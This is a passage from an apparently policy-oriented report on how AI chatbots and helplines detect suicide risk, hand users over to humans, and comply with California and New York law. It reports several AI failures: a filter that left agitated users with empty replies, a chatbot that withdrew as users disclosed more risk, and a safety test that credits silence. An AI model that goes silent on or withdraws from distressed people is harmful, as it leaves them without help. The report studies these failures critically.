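Suppose a man who uses ChatGPT for job applications writes one night that he can't see a reason to send another application. The model may respond well on its own because its developers have trained it to, and companies also put other safeguards around it.

A classifier is a separate program that estimates how likely a message or conversation is to involve a crisis. If its score passes a threshold, the company can display a crisis-line message regardless of what the chatbot writes. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers to recognise signs of crisis and show support in real time. In September 2025, OpenAI was beginning to send chats with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

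The man in this example may get none of this, because he hasn't mentioned suicide. Crisis messages can fail to appear even when the signs are clearer. One health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app maker.

A badly aimed filter can do more harm than good. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked the answer. This happened in 34.2% of attempts in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about suicidal thoughts or suicide planning. The filter's builders probably wanted to stop harmful output, but it left angry and frightened people without an answer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service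 they used to access the model, and people who use the Claude app may never encounter it. The newer Fable 5.1 returned empty replies in 1.7% of attempts.

The episode also shows why a safety test has to fail a model for not answering. If the test gives credit for silence, a filter like this one raises the model's score.

### Reviewers, parents and trusted contacts

None of the safeguards so far connects the user to a person. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that somebody who intends to die needs "to be connected to a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment". ChatGPT refers users to 988 but doesn't connect them, so nobody at 988 knows about them until they call.

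OpenAI employs people to read some flagged conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up. As a rough calculation, suppose software flags 90% of the 1.35 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everybody else. Reviewers would have about 2.1 million people to check each week, 43% of them flagged wrongly. At five minutes each, that would take about 4,400 full-time reviewers. A company of OpenAI's size could hire more reviewers than it has and start with the conversations that score highest, but it would have to become a very different company to staff a worldwide crisis service.

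The alternative is to alert someone the user already knows. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's can get an alert if OpenAI's system detects acute distress and a reviewer agrees. The system doesn't always work. In October 2026, a report found that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The same week, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

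In 2026, OpenAI introduced trusted contacts for adults. A user gives ChatGPT the details of someone they trust, and ChatGPT can contact that person if the user is in distress. Chatterjee (2026), in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, asks in the headline where people can find the feature and warns that setting it up may be hard for someone in a crisis.

Few people look through a menu for a suicide feature while they feel well. If 5% of users set up a contact, and suicidal people do so as often as everyone else, the feature could reach at most 67,500 of the 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI could raise that number by asking every new user to name a contact, as employers do with new staff. ChatGPT could also offer, during a difficult conversation, to send a message to someone the user names, so that the user consents to one message rather than to monitoring.

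The privacy objections to alerts are serious. Rottenberg wrote things to ChatGPT that she told nobody else. If she had expected it to tell her parents, she might have written nothing. An alert can also reach the wrong person, such as a violent partner or a parent who would throw a gay teenager out. False alarms matter more with alerts than with crisis-line messages, which most people can ignore. A mother who gets an alert because her son was writing a crime story can't easily forget it, and he may stop trusting both her and the chatbot.

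An opt-in system deals with most of these objections for adults, because they choose who, if anyone, is alerted. It doesn't much help someone like Rottenberg, who might well have chosen nobody. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it wasn't reporting people at risk of self-harm to the police, to protect their privacy. That is probably the right policy for a company that often doesn't know who or where its users are, given how many false alarms there would be. 988's counsellors may have to send emergency help without consent, but they at least speak to the person first.

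### What California and New York require

California and New York require crisis protocols only for companion chatbots, roughly those that keep up a relationship with the user. The table describes California's SB 243 as Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and the law New York passed with its 2025 budget.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
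| Chatbots covered | Those that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions | Those designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue |
| What triggers a referral | The user expresses suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | The system detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
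| What the operator must do | Have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, refer the user to a crisis service, and publish the protocol online | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address the problem, and refer the user to a crisis service |
| Reporting | Every year from July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | None |
| Remedies | An injured person can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

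It is unclear whether the California and New York laws cover ChatGPT. It probably meets California's definition, because it can remember users and Rottenberg's months with "Harry" look very much like a relationship. New York's definition is narrower, and OpenAI could argue that it didn't design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship, or that the law's exception for research and productivity tools applies. A law that depends on a product's purpose is hard to apply when people use the same product for homework and as a confidant.

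Both laws also require companies to refer users to crisis services, which current chatbots already do fairly well. Displaying a phone number is enough to comply. Neither law requires a person to review the conversation, a warm handover to a crisis line, or any follow-up. California's ban on suicide content goes further and could apply to the farewell notes that Transluce's simulated users obtained. The right to sue may matter more than the protocol. Parents in the same position as Adam Raine's could now point to a specific duty the company had broken, although they would still have to show that the violation caused an injury.

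### The exemption for customer-service bots

Both states exempt bots that businesses use only for customer service. If the electricity customer from the start of this report told her supplier's chatbot that she couldn't go on, neither law would require it to mention a crisis line. AB 1609 would give her a way to reach a person only if she asked for one.

The exemption makes sense for most of these laws' requirements. A parcel company's bot doesn't need to remind people every three hours that it isn't human. But referring someone to a crisis line takes almost no effort, and companies that collect debts or cut off services can expect to hear from suicidal people. Legislators could have exempted customer-service bots from everything except the duty to respond when someone explicitly mentions suicide.

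Tessa would be hard to classify under the two laws, because it wasn't customer service in the ordinary sense, but its course of eight short conversations hardly made it a companion either. A similar chatbot offered by a charity today may fall outside both laws, even though its users are at much higher risk than those of a typical companion app.

### What "evidence-based" can mean

SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't name any. According to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, nearly a dozen states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts, and several use similar wording. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank whose funders include technology companies, published the analysis and says it knows of no highly accurate, widely validated method for predicting suicide or self-harm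 at scale outside clinical settings.

Hanson identifies three problems. The first is that models can miss passive thoughts of suicide. In one test, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. A company that misses such messages will also publish misleading statistics, because its counts will leave out the people who sent them.

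Privacy law also makes it harder to detect risk, because a company has to infer something about a person's mental health, and laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act restrict what companies may do with inferred health data. Removing names from training data doesn't fully solve this, since removing enough detail to protect people can also remove the context a model needs to learn from. If people withdraw consent to the use of their data, developers may lose examples from the group they are trying to help.

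These are real drawbacks, but the analysis overstates how hard the legal standard is to meet. California asks companies to measure suicidal thoughts, which is easier than predicting who will attempt suicide. Clinicians measure suicidal thoughts by asking about them, and the chatbot could have done the same when the user wondered about death. Asking requires no hidden profile of the person's mental health, and someone who was only interested in philosophy could say no.

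A reasonable reading of "evidence-based" is that the company has tested the detector on conversations labelled by clinicians, and knows how many people the detector misses and how many it flags wrongly. DistressBench shows that such labels are possible, at least for single replies. Companies would need to include passive and indirect messages in the test and repeat it whenever they change the model.

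California won't require operators to report those numbers. Operators have to describe their protocols and state how many crisis referrals they issued in the year. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 users at risk. One company's software refers 9,000 of them and 1,000 other people, while the other's refers 2,000 of them and 8,000 other people. Both companies would report 10,000 referrals. To see the difference, the Office of Suicide Prevention would need each company to have clinicians check a random sample of conversations, including some that the software didn't flag.

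## Deciding when to hand over to a human

Anyone who sets up a detector for people at risk has to choose how likely the risk must be before a human takes over. Simple arithmetic shows where to set that threshold and what its limits are.

### The basic rule

Let p be the chance that the person in a conversation is at risk, and L the harm that a handover would avert if they are. Let c be the cost of an unnecessary handover, including the longer wait for everybody else. A handover averts p × L of harm on average, so the AI should make one when

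p × L > c

The AI should hand a person over to a human when p > c/L, where p is the chance that the person is at risk, c is the harm done by an unnecessary handover, and L is the harm done by missing someone at risk. If missing someone at risk is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary handover, the AI should hand over anyone whose chance of being at risk is above 1%. Most of those people will turn out to be safe, even when the rule is working as it should.

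The formula is slightly simplified. Because c arises only when the person wasn't at risk, which has a probability of 1 − p, the exact condition is p × L > (1 − p) × c. Medical statisticians use this version to evaluate tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. The odds at 20% are 20 to 80, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The simple formula would give five times. At a threshold of 1%, the two versions give almost the same answer.

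*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a formula for when an AI agent should pass a task to a more senior one, allowing for the chance that the senior is also wrong. Once the junior agent has an answer, it should pass the task on if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of being right, γ is the cost of passing the task on and L is the cost of an error. When the senior is a human, L is usually smaller than the whole harm the person faces, because the human may not be able to prevent it. Suppose γ is a twentieth of L. If the senior is right 90% of the time, the junior should pass on anything it is less than 85% sure of. If the senior is right only 56% of the time, as Canada's tax agents were in test calls about benefits, the threshold falls to 51%.

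### An invented example

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 contacts, 1% of them from people at risk. It can run its detector at either of two settings, and each handover takes a member of staff 20 minutes.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk it flags (sensitivity) | 90% | 70% |
| Other people it correctly leaves alone (specificity) | 95% | 99% |
| Handovers | 585 | 169 |
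| Correct handovers | 90 | 70 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 30 |
| Staff time | 195 hours | 56 hours |

At the sensitive setting, 15% of the people handed over are at risk, but the choice between settings should depend on the extra handovers. Moving from strict to sensitive adds 416 handovers and finds 20 more people at risk, so only about 5% of the extra handovers are correct. Finding each extra person takes about seven hours of staff time. The sensitive setting is better if missing someone at risk is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely true if the risk is suicide, and probably false if the risk is that a customer will cancel a subscription.

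L is hard to estimate for suicide lines. Hansen, Kannan and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health*, studied 988 and found that states with larger gaps in capacity answered more calls after its launch, but without a detectable fall in suicide deaths. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest short-run reductions, so an organisation shouldn't assume that every answered call saves a life. But L doesn't have to be that large to justify handovers. Suppose only one in 1,000 correct handovers prevents a death. At the sensitive setting, 1,000 correct handovers come with 5,500 false alarms, and together they take about 2,200 hours, a little over one person's working year. Preventing one death would still be a good use of that money, even ignoring any distress the conversations relieve.

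### Whether risk scores are good enough

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or self-harm treated in hospital. The algorithms flagged 45% to 82% of the people who later harmed or killed themselves (sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 91% to 95% of those who didn't (specificity). Of the people flagged, 6% to 17% went on to harm or kill themselves. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening people or deciding who gets priority for treatment.

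Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) had already objected to this kind of conclusion in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*. Fazel helped to develop one of the tools, so he has an interest in the question, but their argument that the right threshold depends on what happens to the people who are flagged follows from the basic rule. They cite an American economic study of primary care, in which offering flagged patients a safety plan and phone calls would be cost-effective if just 0.8% of them went on to attempt suicide. A course of cognitive behavioural therapy costs more, so the figure for that was 1.7%.

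Organisations should therefore use these scores to add human contact, such as an extra phone call, even though a high score is right only 6% of the time. They should not use a low score to withhold contact, because the algorithms miss between 18% and 55% of the people who later harm themselves. Many of the algorithms use health records to predict events months ahead, whereas an AI agent in a conversation can ask people whether they are thinking of harming themselves.

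### Letting the AI decide

A company could leave the decision to the language model handling the conversation. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models make this kind of choice. The models predicted outcomes such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan, then chose whether to act on the prediction or pass it to a human. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and used their choices to work out each model's implicit threshold for handing over.

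The thresholds varied widely, even between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini acted on more than half of its predictions once accuracy reached about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only at 91%. Most models also overestimated their accuracy. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97% across models, but they were right only 75% to 80% of the time.

Instructions helped some models. When a wrong answer was penalized four times as heavily as asking a human, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time without being told about the penalty, 76% when told, and 87% when it was told and also reasoned for longer. Further training on worked calculations brought a different small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to 100%. But the prompt gave that model its chance of being right, which an agent talking to a distressed caller wouldn't have. Without this information, the model fell to about 84%.

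None of the tasks involved anyone in distress, and stronger models are now available. Even so, a company that replaces the model behind its agent may unintentionally change how often the agent asks a human for help, so it should measure this before every switch.

### Why no threshold repairs a shortage of staff

Suppose the organisation in the example has only 100 staff hours, enough for 300 handovers. At the sensitive setting, the detector flags 585 people. If staff take them in no particular order, they reach about 46 of the 90 people at risk. At the strict setting, staff can reach everyone the detector flags, including 70 people at risk, so this setting now does more good. Staff can reach slightly more people at risk, about 76, if they start with the 169 strongest flags and use their remaining time on the weaker ones.

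But if staff have time for only 60 handovers, even a perfect detector leaves 40 of the 100 people at risk without a human to talk to. Changing the threshold can affect who gets a handover, but staff will still have time for only 60.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, c includes the delay that each handover causes for people further back in the queue. With ten staff and 20-minute conversations, somebody becomes free every two minutes, so each extra person in the queue adds two minutes to the wait of everyone behind them. If 30 people are behind, that adds up to an hour of waiting. The best threshold therefore rises as the queue grows. It should fall when the AI becomes less reliable, if the extra errors matter more than the extra congestion. NEDA might have applied that rule if it had known that Tessa's software had changed.

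Wang and Rachev then add a safety limit, a level of risk above which the AI must always hand over. If these mandatory handovers arrive faster than staff can deal with them, any policy will either let the queue grow without end or break the limit. Their simulation is about moderating online content, which can sit in a queue indefinitely. People hang up, so a crisis line in the same position may have a queue of stable length but many abandoned calls.

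Many callers who give up waiting call again. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, studied the phone lines for food benefits in Missouri, where applicants had to complete an interview. Some called ten or twenty times without getting through, and about half of all denials were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. A federal judge ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to due process. Daw and colleagues point out that a standard formula for staffing call centres assumes that callers who give up won't call back, so it underestimates how many staff are needed.

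Because people who fail to get through often call again, answering more calls also reduces the number coming in. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 new people call every hour, staff can answer 80 calls, and half of those who fail to get through try again. Call volume settles at 120 an hour, of which 40 go unanswered. If the agency adds enough staff to answer ten more calls an hour, volume settles at 110 and only 20 go unanswered, a drop of 20 failed calls for ten extra answers. Daw and colleagues also suggest combining a smaller staff increase with other changes, such as shorter calls or less frequent benefit renewals, because Missouri had trouble hiring and keeping people.

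### A queueing model of AI-first helplines

*When AI Listens First* (2026), from Southern Methodist University in Texas, models a mental health helpline on which every caller talks to a generative AI first. The AI is meant to identify risk and provide emotional support, and it may then pass the caller to a human counsellor. The model also accounts for callers waiting and giving up.

The main result is that improving the AI's triage or conversation may not improve the helpline's outcomes once the model includes congestion and abandoned calls.

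Emotional support shows how this could happen. Suppose 60 people call a line every hour, ten of them in serious danger, and the counsellors can answer 40. Twenty callers will leave without reaching a counsellor, however good the AI is. These invented figures show how support could change which 20 they are:

| Whom the AI persuades to wait | Callers in danger who give up | Callers in danger who reach a counsellor |
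|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 4 | 6 |
| Mostly lonely callers who are safe | 7 | 3 |
| Mostly callers in danger | 1 | 9 |

In the second row, people who were happy to chat enjoy talking to the AI and stay on the line, so the queue gets longer and people in danger lose patience. The line's managers would see fewer early hang-ups and the same 40 answered calls, and might well think the AI was helping. If the counsellors had spare time and people were hanging up because they disliked the recorded message, the same AI would be a clear improvement.

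Better triage can help less than expected for a similar reason. When the AI recognises more people at risk, it sends more people to the counsellors, and everyone in the queue waits longer. If the callers in the greatest danger are the quickest to give up waiting, some of the benefit is lost.

The paper also finds that, under mild conditions, developers should put all their effort into either triage or support, depending on how effective each is and how much they reinforce each other. This is hard to accept literally, because an AI with excellent triage and no warmth may drive callers away before they disclose anything, and a comforting one that can't recognise a suicide plan is dangerous. A more sensible reading is that a helpline should bring both up to a minimum standard, then find out what is limiting the service. If counsellors are idle while callers hang up, it should improve support.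 If counsellors are busy with the wrong callers, it should improve triage. If they are busy with the right ones, as they probably were much of the time on South Korea's 109 line, it needs more counsellors.

Supervising the AI takes staff time too. *From Waitlists to Well-Being* (Cai, Likvornik and Zychlinski, 2026) models supervised AI agents that support patients waiting for therapy. If staff on the invented line spent two minutes checking each of the 60 conversations, the checks would occupy two counsellors, and the line would answer fewer calls.

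### What can trigger a handover

Five kinds of trigger are common or easy to build, and each of them tends to miss particular people.

| Trigger | Typical missed case | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The person asks for a human | Someone who doesn't know they can ask, or doesn't want to be a nuisance | Someone with a question the AI could have answered |
| A keyword | Someone who describes a plan without using a listed word | A figure of speech, a novel, or worry about a friend |
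| A risk score | Someone who sounds calm, or speaks unlike the people in the training data | Someone who expresses ordinary frustration dramatically |
| Repeated failure | Someone who politely accepts a wrong answer | Someone with a bad phone connection |
| A decision only a human may take | Someone in danger whose problem needs no such decision | Someone whose case is routine but on the list |

A person's request for a human is the simplest trigger for a handover, and it should work the first time. Repeated failure by the AI is a useful trigger for ordinary service problems, but it brings the human in late. By then the customer may be so angry that the human agent makes less effort, as happened on Taobao.

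The last trigger, which deserves more attention than it gets, is a decision that the organisation doesn't let an AI take alone, such as stopping a benefit, disconnecting a home or sending the police. Like a person's request for a human, this trigger doesn't depend on software judging anyone's feelings. The danger is that a reviewer with 200 cases a day and a button marked "confirm" will approve whatever is on the screen, and so add very little.

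Using several triggers can be better than making one more sensitive. Suppose two triggers each detect 70% of people at risk and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If their errors are independent, handing over when either goes off catches 91 of the 100 people at risk in the earlier example. This takes about 288 handovers, compared with 585 for the single detector that found 90.

Real triggers overlap, so combining them will help less than if they didn't. A keyword list and a risk score both depend on the person's words, so they will often miss the same people. Either one works better combined with a fact from the person's account, such as a disconnection date, than with the other.

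### A warm handover, step by step

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, contrast warm handovers with cold transfers, in which the person taking over gets no context. Customers they surveyed preferred warm handovers even when the wait was longer.

Call centres have a reason to use cold transfers, because an employee who stays on the line can't take the next call. This reason mostly doesn't apply to an AI agent, which can stay with one person while it answers thousands of others. According to 2023 research cited by Dada and colleagues, chatbots typically couldn't make warm transfers. But Clark County's emergency agency now passes on the details its AI has gathered, so technology is no longer the obstacle.

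For a person in distress, a warm handover should work like this:

1. The AI says that it is bringing in a human, and gives an honest estimate of the wait.
2. It sends the human a short summary, the person's exact words about any danger, and everything it has advised or promised.
3. It stays in the conversation. The person keeps their place in the queue, and moves up if they say something more alarming.
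4. The human reads the notes before speaking, and shows it, so that the person doesn't have to start again.
5. The AI leaves only when the person has replied to the human.
6. If the connection drops at any point, a human tries to contact the person again.

The person's exact words matter because a summary can tone down a threat. A record of the agent's advice lets the human taking over correct mistakes like the one Air Canada's chatbot made.

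Giving someone a phone number meets none of these conditions. News From The States quotes Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist at the American health provider Kaiser, who noticed patients going through an app or non-clinical call-centre staff, or just getting a number to call. She objects that this makes patients "their own care coordinators", even though people with depression typically lack motivation and follow-through. As a result, those in most need of a handover often struggle to complete one by themselves.

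### When no human is free

Researchers don't know whether an AI should keep talking to a suicidal person when it can't reach a human. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six chatbots but didn't settle the question. Two of them, Claude and Grok 3, consistently invited the user to continue, while the others rarely or never did. Continuing may help the person feel supported until somebody is available. But because software can't keep anyone safe, it may be more responsible to stop and firmly tell the person to contact a crisis service.

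Continuing the conversation seems better in most cases, as long as the AI says plainly that it isn't a counsellor and keeps trying to reach one. Someone who has just disclosed a suicide plan may take silence as rejection. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports on a chatbot that became less engaged as the danger grew. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) criticises chatbots that respond to a crisis with a standard referral and no immediate help.

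The organisation should also have a human alternative ready, as 988 does with its backup centres. A callback at a stated time is acceptable for less urgent problems. California's 15-minute standard is reasonable for a refund but much too slow for someone who has the means of suicide at hand.

If the AI can take actions that need human approval, the organisation needs a default for when nobody is available to give it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats an action as refused if no operator can review it while it is still reversible. For example, if an agent proposes to disconnect a frightened woman's electricity and nobody is free to check, her electricity stays on. The framework also requires the organisation to plan its handover rules and staffing together, because an overloaded team can't provide real oversight.

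But there is no equivalent default for a person in danger, because refusing to act harms them, so mandatory handovers need staff reserved for them. An organisation can let customers with billing questions wait on a busy evening, but it shouldn't raise the threshold for handing over suicidal callers to shorten the queue.

### Ending a contact with an abusive person

Call centres commonly let staff warn an abusive caller and hang up if the abuse continues. This is meant to protect workers, which some countries now require employers to do. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Mandate Steps against Customer Abuse in Oct. 2026*, companies in Japan must prepare measures against customer abuse from 1 October 2026. Legal 500's *Strengthening the Prevention of Workplace Harassment* explains that behaviour counts as abuse only if it comes from a customer or someone similar, goes beyond what is socially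 acceptable, and harms the employee's working environment. Shouting, demands for a forced apology and very long phone calls can qualify.

An AI agent isn't an employee, so unless a member of staff is listening, shouting at one doesn't meet the third condition and the usual reason for hanging up doesn't apply.

Anthropic has given a different reason for letting models end conversations, which is that the models' own welfare might matter. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company announced that the two models could end conversations in its consumer chat products in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. It said it was highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but wanted easy ways to reduce the risk to their welfare in case they do. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and a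 "pattern of apparent distress" when users kept asking for them, and it tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. Anthropic added that the feature has some relevance to alignment and safeguards.

These tests are weak evidence that a model suffers, because we should expect a model trained to refuse harmful requests to show an aversion to them. The case for letting the model end chats depends more on how little this disrupts users. The model may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user explicitly asks. The user can then immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

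| | Human call-centre agent | Claude in Anthropic's chat products |
|---|---|---|
| Whom ending the contact protects | The worker | Possibly the model |
| What comes first | Usually a warning | Several attempts to redirect the conversation |
| What the person loses | Their call, and perhaps their place in a queue | That conversation, though they can start another at once |
| Exception for people at risk | Depends on the organisation | Yes, for imminent risk |

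A benefits agency or an electricity company shouldn't simply copy Anthropic's feature. Its customers can't get their payments or power anywhere else, so being cut off may harm them far more than it would harm someone using a general chatbot. Its AI is also more likely to get messages from people who are abusive *because* they are in trouble. A man who swears at the bot after his disability payment stops may also be at risk.

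The exception for people at risk also depends on the model detecting them. If it detects 90% of them, one in ten doesn't get the protection. In a consumer app that person can start again, but on a phone line they may not call back.

An AI service agent should therefore rarely end a contact because of abuse alone. It can ignore the insults, say once that it will keep working on the problem, and do so. If the case needs a human, the organisation still has to protect that employee, and passing on a screaming caller without warning would defeat the purpose of the Japanese law. The AI can instead send the facts of the case, without the insults, to the employee, who can then fix the problem and reply in writing. If there is any sign of danger, the AI should connect the person to a trained human by voice or chat straight away, and tell that human about the abuse beforehand.
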